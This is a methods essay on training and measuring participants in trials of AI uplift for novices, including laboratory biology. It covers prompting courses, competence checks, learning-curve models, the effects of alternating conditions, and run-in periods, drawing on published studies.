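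This doesn't show that the course was useless. Without it, the doctors in Pakistan might have scored 50% with GPT-4o, or they might have scored 71% anyway. We can't tell which, because the trial had no untrained group using GPT-4o. The two trials also used different models, Qazi's participants worked in a different health system, and one set of scores is a mean while the other is a median. The doctors with lower scores had more room to improve. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, required every doctor to complete at least ten hours of training before taking part. So the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained doctors, just as Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access on trained novices.

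Results can also change when only the task does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 US doctors decided how to manage patients' care, which has no single right answer. As in Goh and colleagues' trial, some had GPT-4 and the rest had only conventional resources, but this time the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher, a difference nobody could have predicted from the amount of training.

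To isolate the effect of the course, a trial would need a comparison group of doctors from the same hospitals who used the same model on the same cases but had not taken the course. Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a comparable untrained group. *From Tool to Teammate* describes another response to Goh and colleagues' result, a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to support collaboration on a diagnosis. These instructions supply some of the prompting skill that doctors would otherwise need. An uplift trial could do the same, but it would then measure the combined effect of the model and its designers' skill.

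### Do newer models need less skill?

All the models named in these experiments are now old. If better models understand clumsy requests, people may have less need for a prompting tutorial.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In one experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture using either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. They had up to 25 minutes and made at least ten attempts. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote 24% longer prompts.

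The researchers also ran the old model's prompts through the new one. This produced only about half of the improvement, and the other half came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. The longer prompts did no better than the old ones on DALL-E 2. In another experiment, 1,857 people designed a logo, a task with no single correct result. The better model accounted for more than 90% of the gain, and adaptation for only about 7%. Skill therefore mattered more when there was a precise target, and most laboratory procedures are closer to that case than to designing a logo. But participants adapted by trial and error, without training, which weakens the case for tutorials even though it shows that skill matters.

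Jahani and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple formula for the quality of the result:

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ is the user's prompting skill and $x$ is the effort spent on prompts. Quality rises with all three and levels off towards a ceiling of 1. The researchers assume that extra effort is almost no burden, so users get close to the ceiling, where a better model narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled users.

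When scores are further from the ceiling, the same formula can give the opposite result. Suppose two people with skills of 0.2 and 0.4 each put in an effort of 20. With a weak model ($\theta = 0.025$) they score 10% and 18%. With a model twice as capable they score 18% and 33%, so the gap grows from about 9 points to 15. The gap closes only when the model becomes very good, and at $\theta = 1$ both score 98% or more. For a fixed amount of effort, skill matters more as the model improves until quality reaches about 63%, and less after that. The formula is only a sketch, but it explains how better models could make skill less important for writing a memo but not yet for assembling DNA, where fewer than a fifth of Hong and colleagues' novices succeeded.

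Most tests of prompting on text models don't involve human users. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reviews evidence that structured prompts help older models a lot, whereas reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often do as well or better with a plain request. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompting techniques across three generations of models on a standard set of maths problems and found that the best technique changed as the models improved. A tutorial that teaches specific phrasings can therefore go out of date within a year or so, and advice such as "think step by step" probably already has.

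But wording is only part of the skill. A novice in a laboratory also has to mention the relevant details, realise that the model can analyse a photograph of the cells, and notice when an answer is implausible and ask again. Benchmarks can't measure any of this, because the researchers supply a complete question. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the gap between models and their users persisted into 2025. Newer models probably make clever phrasing matter less, but nobody has tested with a randomised tutorial whether they make the rest of the skill matter less.

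### From short written tasks to laboratory work

The experiments that randomly assigned a tutorial lasted minutes or hours, and their participants produced text. Hong and colleagues' trial lasted 156 hours, and its end products were living cells and virus particles. It is unclear which of the tutorials' effects would carry over to a trial like this.

The effect on adoption seems the most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend much on the task. People who don't open the model can't gain from it, whether they are writing an exam answer or culturing cells. This effect would matter most in a short trial with optional access and reluctant participants. In an eight-week trial, people have plenty of time to try the model on their own, and Hong and colleagues' AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. To help there, a tutorial would have to change which features people used, such as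 sending photographs, and none of these experiments shows that a tutorial can do that for weeks afterwards. In May, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) registered an experiment, *Moving Laggards*, that should help. They plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to AI training, email nudges, both or neither, and to track whether people keep using the tools.

Over-reliance could also carry over to the laboratory, where it might do more harm. A consultant who trusted GPT-4 too much wrote one wrong recommendation, but a novice who trusts a wrong DNA sequence may order the wrong materials and not find out for days. However, a failed experiment is hard to overlook, whereas the consultants had no sign that they had chosen the wrong brand. Novices who can try as often as they like may learn to distrust the model on the steps where it fails.

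The benefit on the shoe task is the hardest to transfer to lab work. Graders rewarded better writing and ideas, so a slightly better prompt could earn a slightly higher score. In cell culture, the cells either survive or die, and much of the difficulty is in handling them, which a prompting course does not teach. Models also refuse some requests on dangerous tasks, but they had little reason to refuse to help design a shoe or diagnose a patient.

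Even if the shoe result transferred in full, a laboratory trial would be too small to detect it. Suppose access to a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, and a tutorial enlarges this gain by the same 13%, bringing the success rate to about 21.3%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the tutorial's contribution. Trials of a realistic size could reliably detect only tutorial effects much larger than the one Dell'Acqua and colleagues found.

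## What should the training teach, and how can a trial check that it worked?

A trial would need thousands of people to detect a modest benefit from a tutorial in its final results. It is much cheaper to find out whether participants learned what the tutorial taught, because researchers can test the skill directly. First they have to decide which skills to teach. There are four main candidates, and participants can practise each on something harmless:

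- Knowing the features means knowing that a model can look at a photograph, read a document or search the web, and that other models may do better. Someone whose new shelf leans to one side can send a picture of it instead of trying to describe it.
- Stating requirements means telling the model everything the answer has to satisfy. "Plan some dinners" leaves out that there are four people to feed, one is a vegetarian and the oven is broken.
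- Checking answers includes knowing when to distrust them. Someone who asks a model for the last train home should look it up on the railway's website too.
- Persisting means carrying on after a disappointing answer. If a bicycle brake still squeals after cleaning, the cyclist should tell the model so and describe the brake pads, not give up or repeat the question.

The features take only minutes to teach, although 40% of Hong and colleagues' AI group apparently never sent a picture after a course that covered how to do so. The other three skills are harder to teach, and most of the evidence is about stating requirements and checking answers.

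### Learning to state requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 32 people with little experience of prompting to one of two kinds of training. They analysed the 30 who stayed engaged, 15 in each group. Everyone had a 20-minute pre-test, 40 minutes of training and a 20-minute post-test.

In both tests, participants saw examples of a simple game, such as Connect4, and a chatbot, such as a travel adviser, and had to write a prompt for each that would make a model reproduce it. The researchers had a list of requirements for each program, for example that the travel adviser should start every reply with a short summary. A participant's score was the average of two percentages: the share of the requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the share of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

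The comparison group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial with the usual advice to give clear instructions, assign the model a persona, specify a format, limit the scope and include examples. They then practised alone with ChatGPT on two programs, Tetris and an email proofreader. The other group spent the session on the same two programs with an automated tutor, describing the requirements in conversation without writing a full prompt. The tutor gave a hint when they missed a requirement and showed them an expert's wording when they got one right. If they described one wrongly or vaguely, it could show them a game with the resulting flaw, such as Tetris pieces that moved upwards.

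| | Standard tutorial | Requirement training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test score | 24.8% | 21.9% |
| Gain in the post-test | 0.7 points | 19.1 points |
| Gain when a newer model, o3-mini, followed the prompts | 2 points | 23 points |
| People who changed a requirement when revising a prompt | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

A gain of 19 points is large for 40 minutes of training, but half of the score is for listing requirements, which the tutor made participants practise. That half rose by 25.4 points, and the half that measures the model's output rose by 12.7. The smaller gain should matter more for an uplift trial, since it measures what people produce with a model. Even after training, the average score was only 41% and the best was 63%.

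The two courses also differed in both content and feedback, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the results. Ma and colleagues suspect the feedback, because beginners' prompts were so poor that ChatGPT's replies gave them few clues about what to fix, and several became frustrated. If they are right, a trial that shows participants a video and then lets them try the AI on their own may teach them almost nothing.

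The experiment used GPT-4o, but its main lesson has held up so far. The gain was larger when o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, ran the same prompts. A better model follows instructions more faithfully, but it still lacks the information the user left out. An automatic prompt rewriter did not fix this either, raising the tutorial group's gain to only 7.3 points.

Participants in this experiment could work out the requirements by studying the examples. But a novice in a laboratory often doesn't know which details matter, so teaching them to state their requirements is not enough. A course can teach more general habits, such as reporting what equipment they have, what they have tried and what happened, and asking the model what other information would help.

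The experiment also shows why "keep trying" is poor advice by itself. When the researchers asked the tutorial group to revise a prompt after seeing the result, five of the 15 changed nothing and eight changed only the wording or grammar, whereas a useful follow-up adds information. People may also stop too early. *Use Me Wisely* (Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that several people dropped out of an online prompting exercise because they felt unable to improve their prompts after two attempts.

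### Learning when to distrust an answer

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method called IntegrAI for teaching people when to rely on an AI system. It has six steps:

1. Researchers record how well people do a task alone, and when they accept the AI's answers if they have them.
2. An algorithm looks for groups of similar examples where people's habits are wrong, because they trust the AI when they would do better alone or ignore it when it would do better.
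3. A language model describes each group in words, such as "highways at night with little traffic". The algorithm finds examples that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model rewrites it.
4. New participants try the task and read a card that gives the AI's average accuracy, people's average accuracy, and the kinds of example on which the AI does unusually well or badly.
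5. They take a lesson on each group. They answer one example with the AI's answer on offer, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the general rule with more examples.
6. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw live recommendations about whether to use the AI on each example.

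| Who answered | Traffic lights: accuracy | Exam questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and live recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons) but did not improve accuracy on the exam questions. Everyone, with or without lessons, had read the card, so these differences measure the effect of the lessons alone. The one clear success involved an image-recognition system, and the only test with a language model found no benefit.

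Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure on exam questions. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful. The first reason matters more for an uplift trial, because a novice in biology is in much the same position as those people. The model is usually more accurate than the novice, so trusting it is usually right, and noticing an error doesn't give the novice the correct answer.

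Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked again at the exam questions in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They argued that accuracy was the wrong measure of the lessons, and asked people to predict when the model would fail. Of their 20 participants, 18 got better at this after the lessons. But the study had no untaught group, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions again.

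The lessons also backfired on some topics. Participants' accuracy at anticipating the model's failures fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied the rules to questions that the rules didn't fit, so even a nearly correct rule can do harm. Rules may also become outdated when the model changes. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had five weaknesses that met their threshold for teaching, while GPT-4o had only one. Teaching a list of a model's weak spots would be a poor use of training time in an eight-week trial that might get a new model halfway through.

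A general habit of checking is safer to teach, but asking the model to explain itself doesn't count as a check. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Confident wording has a similar effect, since people read an unhedged statement as confident and may overestimate how reliable it is (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025).

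The sources a model cites are not much safer to rely on. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 82.6% of medical questions correctly with a model's help and 70.8% without it. They also judged whether the model's sources supported its answers. When they thought a source did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The study didn't randomly assign supporting sources, and a doctor who already believed an answer may have judged its source generously. Still, the result suggests that participants should learn to look for evidence that the model didn't choose, such as a reference book, a calculation or a small test.

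### Why practice should come from another subject

Vendor-neutral material teaches features that most products share and favours no company. Task-neutral material uses examples unrelated to the trial's task. Hong and colleagues' course was vendor-neutral, and its exercises were generic but close to biology.

There are two reasons to go further and choose practice tasks from outside the trial's subject. Exercises in the subject may teach some of it, which would make it less clear what the trial measures. They also make it harder to tell who has learned to use the model, since a participant may do well on a task about cells because they remember school biology. Ma and colleagues chose everyday programs over specialised ones for this reason, so that the difficulty would lie in stating requirements.

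The argument against neutral material is that prompting skill may not transfer well between tasks. Ognibene and colleagues say that good prompting depends heavily on the task and the field, and recommend that a subject expert and a language model expert write the guidance together. In an uplift trial, such guidance would be coaching. Ma and colleagues found that practice on Tetris helped with other games, but those are similar tasks, and the researchers say it is unclear how much further the skill would transfer.

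One compromise is to train participants on a task that has the form of the real one but a different subject. Laboratory work involves long procedures, a choice of materials, judgments by eye and mistakes that show up later. Repairing a bicycle involves all of these and teaches no biology. Baking sourdough would be a worse choice because it involves keeping a living culture healthy.

Vendor-neutral training still has to cover the tools participants will use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that its video and voice interface, which was less polished than public products, made some problems worse. A few minutes of practice on the trial's own devices would be worth adding.

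### The competence check

A competence check should ask participants to do what the course taught, on an exercise they haven't seen. Many studies use weaker checks. Ognibene and colleagues, for example, asked a question whose answer was hidden in their training video, which shows who watched it but not who learned anything. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), an experiment on teaching people about AI, used a final test that included questions on topics outside the one participants had studied. Uplift trials should do the same, because their participants need skills that carry over to a new subject.

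The best time for the check is straight after the course, in the same session and before random assignment. If researchers leave it until later, participants may miss it. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a training programme in which a scheduling mishap meant that only three of the 13 trainees in the first round took the final test.

Anyone who fails the check should get a short extra lesson and then take a second version. If the trial is meant to measure the effect of AI on practised users, researchers can exclude people who fail again, as long as they report how many they excluded. But if it is meant to measure the effect on ordinary novices, researchers should keep these people, because many ordinary novices would fail too. Excluding people before assignment changes which population the trial describes, but the comparison stays fair because both groups still come from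 the same pool.

Dropping people who fail the check after they have been assigned to groups can make a useless model appear to provide uplift. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and the model doesn't help at all. In each group, 20 people learn so carelessly that they would fail the check, and none of them finishes the task. Of the other 80, 20 finish, so both groups have a success rate of 20%. If the researchers give the check only to the AI group and drop the people who fail it, that group's success rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25%, while the control group's stays at 20%. The risk ratio is then 1.25, as large as the one that Hong and colleagues found for growing cells.

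Giving the check to both groups after assignment would shrink this bias but might not remove it. People who have just learned that they won't get the AI have little reason to try hard on a test of how well they use it, so the researchers would drop different kinds of people from each group.

Studies often drop people after assignment. Ma and colleagues dropped two of their 32 participants, and Mozannar and colleagues excluded anyone who failed every attention check. Attendance rules raise the same problem. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the gap in growing cells was significant only when they excluded participants who missed too many sessions.

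Checking participants' skill before assignment also lets researchers give each group a similar mix of high and low scorers, and later compare the model's effect on high scorers with its effect on low scorers. If only high scorers gain from the model, lack of skill is probably holding the others back. The comparison would be imprecise in a trial of 150 people, and high scorers may differ in other ways, such as general ability. Even so, it would be better evidence than asking participants how much they have used AI.

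### Refreshers and logs

In an eight-week trial, participants may have forgotten some of their training by the time they reach the harder tasks. A refresher could be a half-hour session with one new exercise for each skill, starting with the skills that most people missed in the check, and a few minutes on any new models. Mozannar and colleagues similarly used a second pass through missed lessons. The researchers should set the dates beforehand, and the instructor should not answer questions about the trial's tasks, since that would be live coaching. None of the trials discussed so far has tested whether refreshers help.

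Researchers can use logs to check whether people use what they learned. Software can count some actions, such as uploading a photograph, switching models or opening another website soon after getting an answer. These counts can miss actions if the records are incomplete. Hong and colleagues' records, for example, missed every picture sent to Claude. Someone has to read the messages to check for other skills, such as stating requirements.

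A language model can do some of the reading, but researchers should check its work by coding a sample of the messages by hand and comparing. Ognibene and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions and a few examples of 17 features of prompts, such as assigning the model a role, and asked it which ones appeared in learners' prompts. It was right 69% of the time on average. On four of the six features with detailed figures, it was less accurate than always giving the more common answer would have been. For example, none of the learners' prompts told the chatbot when to stop asking questions, so answering "no" every time would have scored 100%, while GPT-4 scored 85%. Newer models should do better, but researchers should still check them.

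Logs are most informative alongside the competence check. If a participant sent the AI a photograph in the check but never in the laboratory, they knew how and either saw no need or didn't think of it, so a refresher might help. If they failed that part of the check, the course didn't teach them the skill.

### An example: a half-day course

A four-hour course for a laboratory biology trial could use only exercises that don't involve biology, though nobody has tested this design. Participants would practise on bicycle repair and everyday planning, and take the competence check on sewing machines. They would use the same laptops and phones as in the trial.

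| Time | Exercise | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1: features | Photograph a badly adjusted gear and ask what is wrong; upload a long manual and ask for one setting; search for a current price; put one question to two models | Answer sheet for each exercise |
| Hour 2: requirements | Study three weekly rotas from a repair shop, then write a prompt that would produce a fourth | Checklist of the requirements they missed, then a rewrite |
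| Hour 3: checking | Mark 20 prepared answers as reliable or not, then check each against a source that the model did not supply | The correct verdicts; missed answers come back at the end |
| Hour 4, first 25 minutes: follow-ups | Work through a repair in which the model's first two suggestions fail | Notes on which follow-ups gave the model new information |
| Hour 4, last 35 minutes: competence check | One new exercise for each skill, on sewing machines | Score for each skill |

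In hour 3, half of the prepared answers should be wrong, and wrong answers should come with explanations and sources as often as right ones. Otherwise participants would learn that a source means an answer is correct.

The check gives participants five minutes to use a photograph to find a threading mistake, and ten minutes for each of the other parts. They write a prompt from sample results, judge ten answers, and fix a fault that takes at least two follow-ups. For the ten answers, a pass mark of eight would keep out most people who guess. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would reach it with a probability of

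$$\frac{45+10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 5.5\%,$$

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly eight, nine and ten right. With a second attempt on new answers, the chance rises to about 11%. The prompt-writing part needs a gentler mark. Ma and colleagues' participants averaged 41% after their training, so a mark of 80% would fail almost everyone, and researchers should set it from a pilot.

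Anyone who fails a part gets 20 more minutes on that skill and a second version of the exercise. The researchers record the scores before they assign people to groups. In an eight-week trial, they could hold refreshers in the third and fifth weeks.

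## How much do participants improve by themselves during a trial?

People also learn to use a model by using it. Over eight weeks this could teach them more than any half-day course, but a trial that lasts an afternoon leaves hardly any time for it.

A learning curve shows how performance with the model changes with hours of use. A simple version is

$$p(t) = P - (P - p_0)\,e^{-t/k}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that someone succeeds at a task after $t$ hours of using the model, $p_0$ is a beginner's chance, and $P$ is a fully practised user's chance. The time constant $k$ is the number of hours a person takes to close about 63% of the gap between $p_0$ and $P$. After another $k$ hours, they have closed about 63% of what was left.

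If a trial lasts $T$ hours and spreads its tasks evenly, the AI group's success rate is the average of $p$ over that time:

$$\bar{p} = P - (P - p_0)\,\frac{k}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/k}\right)$$

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that beginners succeed 20% of the time, practised users succeed 50% of the time, and $k$ is 20 hours. In a 6-hour trial the AI group averages

$$0.50 - 0.30 \times \frac{20}{6} \times \left(1 - e^{-0.3}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

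which is barely above a beginner's rate. In a trial of 156 hours, the length of Hong and colleagues', the average is about 0.46. Now suppose that participants first take a course worth four hours of use. They start at 0.25 instead of 0.20 and average about 0.29 in the 6-hour trial. The same course would add less than one percentage point to the average of the 156-hour trial, because most of those participants would have caught up anyway.

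These results depend heavily on $k$, the pace of learning, which none of the trials discussed so far has measured for laboratory work. The table shows the results for different values of $k$, with the other numbers held constant.

| Time constant $k$ | 6-hour trial | 6-hour trial after 4 hours of practice | 156-hour trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 20 hours | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
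| 200 hours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

A short course brings participants close to their full skill with AI if they learn within a few hours. If they need hundreds of hours, the course makes almost no difference, and even an eight-week trial mostly measures people who are still learning.

The formula counts hours of use, which can be far fewer than the hours in the trial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory spent much of each session handling cells and liquids. A participant who used the models for one hour of each four-hour session would have had 39 hours of practice by the end, and their average in the invented example would be 0.37 instead of 0.46. Participants who rarely used the models were still beginners in the last week.

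The formula also assumes that people get better by using the model, but they may not. Ma and colleagues' comparison group watched a video and practised alone with ChatGPT, and barely improved. Finally, the formula treats $P$ as fixed, although a new model can change it suddenly.

### Progress on a problem and skill with the model

Zhang's team collected data that look like a learning curve. Participants recorded their best answer so far, and their confidence in it, every 30 minutes. On most sets of questions, the AI group's scores rose over time, while the control group's hardly changed.

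These scores measure progress on a problem rather than skill at using a model. A participant who asks more questions, reads the replies and corrects an early mistake will have a better answer after three hours than after one, even if their skill hasn't changed. To see whether their skill improved, we would have to compare the first question they asked the model with their twentieth.

The first cohort's records could be used to compare participants' early and late answers, since each person answered about 20 questions with AI. The time limits allowed them up to about 40 hours each with the models. Participants always moved on to whichever set of questions had the fewest finished answers, so their early and late questions should have been a fairly similar mix. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it and Zhang's team found no significant effect on the results,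 so it would probably not distort the comparison much.

One reason to expect slow learning in that cohort is that the researchers who ran the sessions could not have told participants which of their answers were wrong on most questions. As a precaution against bias, the researchers did not have the correct answers to those questions. People can't easily learn which requests to the AI work if they never find out which answers were right. Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45 on average.

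About 15 people worked through the six parts of the long virology design problem in order, taking up to 11 hours. If those with AI were quickly learning to use it, they should have pulled ahead in the later parts. They tied with the control group on the first part, did better on the fourth, and did worse on the second, third and fifth. But the parts covered different material and the groups were very small, so this is weak evidence against fast learning.

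Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got much better feedback. They could see whether their cells survived, and they could get sequencing results for their assembled DNA within 24 hours. Even so, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks 2 and 8. General fatigue doesn't seem to explain the fall, since the AI and control groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout.

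Participants may still have learned while that belief fell. Someone who finds out that a model gives wrong DNA sequences has learned something useful and will also think less of the model. The later tasks were harder, which may have lowered belief too. Belief can be a poor guide to results. The AI group needed fewer attempts to succeed at growing cells, the task on which the models seem to have helped most.

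### Experienced developers and a new tool

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether practice made a difference. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

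Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%.

One objection is that most of the developers were new to Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers gave them basic live training, checked that each could get Cursor to edit files and could undo its changes, and offered feedback during the trial. But a developer could pass that simple check without being an expert.

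Becker and colleagues looked for an effect of practice in three ways:

- They compared developers who had used Cursor before with those who had not, and found a similar slowdown in both.
- They dropped the earliest AI tasks that each developer did, up to the first eight, and the slowdown stayed about the same.
- They grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor by then, including use before the trial. Across the first 50 hours, more practice made no clear difference.

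These checks make it unlikely that the developers were held back by basic skills they would have picked up in a few sessions, but they are much weaker evidence about slower learning. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed, or 8.5 each on average, so dropping the first eight leaves almost no tasks from a typical developer. At two hours per task, that developer got only about 17 hours of practice during the trial. If mastering Cursor takes hundreds of hours, the trial was far too short for most of them to do it.

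Beyond 50 hours of Cursor use, tasks seemed to go about 25% faster when AI was allowed, but all of that data came from one developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This person was slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group reduces the estimated speedup to about zero. The group is therefore weak evidence either way, and Becker and colleagues accept that far more experience might produce a speedup.

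They also point out that heavy AI users may lose some of their ability to work without it. A practised user's uplift could then keep growing after their work with AI stopped improving, because their work without it got worse. A learning curve for uplift therefore depends on changes in people's work both with and without AI, and the formula above covers only one of these.

The developers' estimates are the most worrying result for uplift trials, because the developers had used the tool for hours and still got the direction of its effect wrong. Hong and colleagues' participants seem to have made the opposite mistake, losing faith in models that probably gave them some help. Asking participants whether they have improved therefore can't replace testing them.

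### Was it practice or better tools?

The research organisation METR, which ran the first developer trial, began a second one in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

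The first figure could reflect practice, better software, or both, and we can't tell how much each contributed. The slowdown in early 2025 had become a speedup within a year, but by then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Both intervals include no effect, so there may have been no speedup.

The returning developers did better than the new ones, as we'd expect if practice helped, but the intervals overlap widely and the two groups worked on different kinds of projects. The new recruits were also not beginners, because by late 2025 many open-source developers used these tools every day.

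METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have sped up most.

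A biology trial that recruits practised users could have the same problem. The people who have learned most from using AI may be the least willing to spend eight weeks in a control group, so the volunteers would be less skilled, or less keen, than the practised users they are meant to represent. Higher pay or a shorter trial would help, but a shorter trial would leave less time for learning.

### What months of use seem to do

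Companies that run chatbots can follow many more people for much longer. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that people who had used Claude for longer tried higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the analysis used a million conversations from one week in February 2026, and people with at least six months' use still had an advantage after controlling for task type, model, country and use case. That advantage was 3 to 4 percentage points, according to AI Native Landscape, a secondary summary.

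That is a small gain for six months, compared with the 30 points between beginner and expert in the invented example. But putting it into the formula would be a mistake, because most people ask a chatbot for everyday things that it does fairly well even for beginners, which leaves little room to improve. A laboratory novice who gets wrong advice about DNA has much more room, if better questions would get better advice. Months are also a crude measure of practice, since one person may use Claude for an hour a month and another for an hour a day.

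The comparison could overstate learning, because people who get poor results from a chatbot tend to give up on it, and those who remain after six months would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything. It could also understate learning, because experienced users may bring harder problems within the same type of task. To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first day and include those who quit.

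Experience with AI is also different from experience with the work. AI Native Landscape describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which an AI tool raised productivity by 34% for those with less than two months in the job, but by almost nothing for the most experienced. A novice in an uplift trial can be new to both the work and AI. Inexperience with the work may increase what they gain from AI, while inexperience with AI may reduce it.

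### When the same people alternate

If people improve during a trial, the order in which they do tasks can bias the result. Zhang's team had only ten people in its first cohort, too few to split into two groups and compare, so each person alternated between questions with AI and questions without it. Comparing each person with themselves kept differences in ability from affecting the result, but the researchers had to make sure that the AI questions did not come at a more favourable time.

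Strictly alternating between questions with and without AI removes most of the bias caused by participants improving during a trial. Suppose someone answers 40 questions, half of them with AI, and gets steadily better at biology questions in general, gaining 10 percentage points between the first and the last. If they do 20 questions without AI and then 20 with it, the AI questions come 20 places later on average, so even a useless model would appear to give an uplift of about 5 points. If they alternate, starting without AI, the AI questions come only one place later, and the false uplift is about a quarter of a point. Starting half of the participants with AI and half without would remove even that.

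Alternation doesn't prevent carry-over, where something from one condition affects performance in the next. If a model explains a virology technique to someone on Monday, they still understand it on Tuesday, when they have to work without AI. This raises the no-AI score and makes the uplift look smaller. Even a little carry-over would matter in Zhang's trial because the scores were so low. If carry-over had raised accuracy without AI from 4% to the 5% that the team measured, the true ratio between the two conditions would have been about 4.25 instead of 3.4.

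Carry-over can also make uplift look larger. People who have grown used to AI may put less effort into questions they must answer without it, as some of METR's developers seem to have done. A predictable order of conditions makes this easier, because people can save their energy for the next one. The first developer trial had a related problem, because developers learned which tasks allowed AI and then chose the order in which to do them. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers saving the no-AI tasks for when they were fresh, but could not rule it out.

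Researchers could check some of this by randomising the order within pairs of questions, so that each person does one question in every pair with AI and one without but can't predict which comes first. They could then test whether people's no-AI scores are higher after an AI question on the same subject. They could also compare the uplift in the first ten pairs with the uplift in the last ten to see whether people gained more from the model with practice. Without that comparison, an alternating trial gives a single average that combines people's results as beginners with their results as experienced users.

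Alternating participants between AI and no AI would not suit a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'. Once a model has helped a novice learn to keep cells alive, the novice keeps that skill when working without AI, so carry-over would be nearly complete. The only workable design is to give each person AI throughout or not at all.

### Run-in periods

A run-in period is time at the start of a trial, before results count, when participants get used to the tools and the routine. Unlike a tutorial, it is mostly practice. It is meant to move people along the learning curve so that the trial measures users with some experience.

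The formula shows how long this could take. After a run-in of $r$ hours, the share of the gap between beginner and practised user that remains is $e^{-r/k}$. To close 90% of the gap, participants need

$$r = k \ln 10 \approx 2.3k,$$

which is 46 hours if $k$ is 20. Half of the gap would take only 14 hours. Each further hour achieves less than the one before, so a run-in will usually stop well short of full practice. A run-in of 20 hours for all 153 people in Hong and colleagues' trial would have added about 13% to the participants' hours, and would have closed 63% of the gap.

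Researchers need a rough estimate of $k$ to choose a sensible length for the run-in, and they can get one from a pilot by giving people new exercises of equal difficulty at intervals. With the invented numbers, success would rise from 20% at the start to 39% after 20 hours, which a pilot of 100 people would probably detect even if each person did only one exercise each time. If scores are still rising at the end of the planned run-in, the run-in is too short. If scores never rise, the participants either had nothing left to learn or were not learning from practice, and researchers would need to compare them with skilled users to find out which.

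Feedback may matter more than the length of the run-in, because a longer run-in without feedback may only give people more time to settle into bad habits. The exercises therefore need checkable answers. Like tutorial exercises, they should also come from outside biology.

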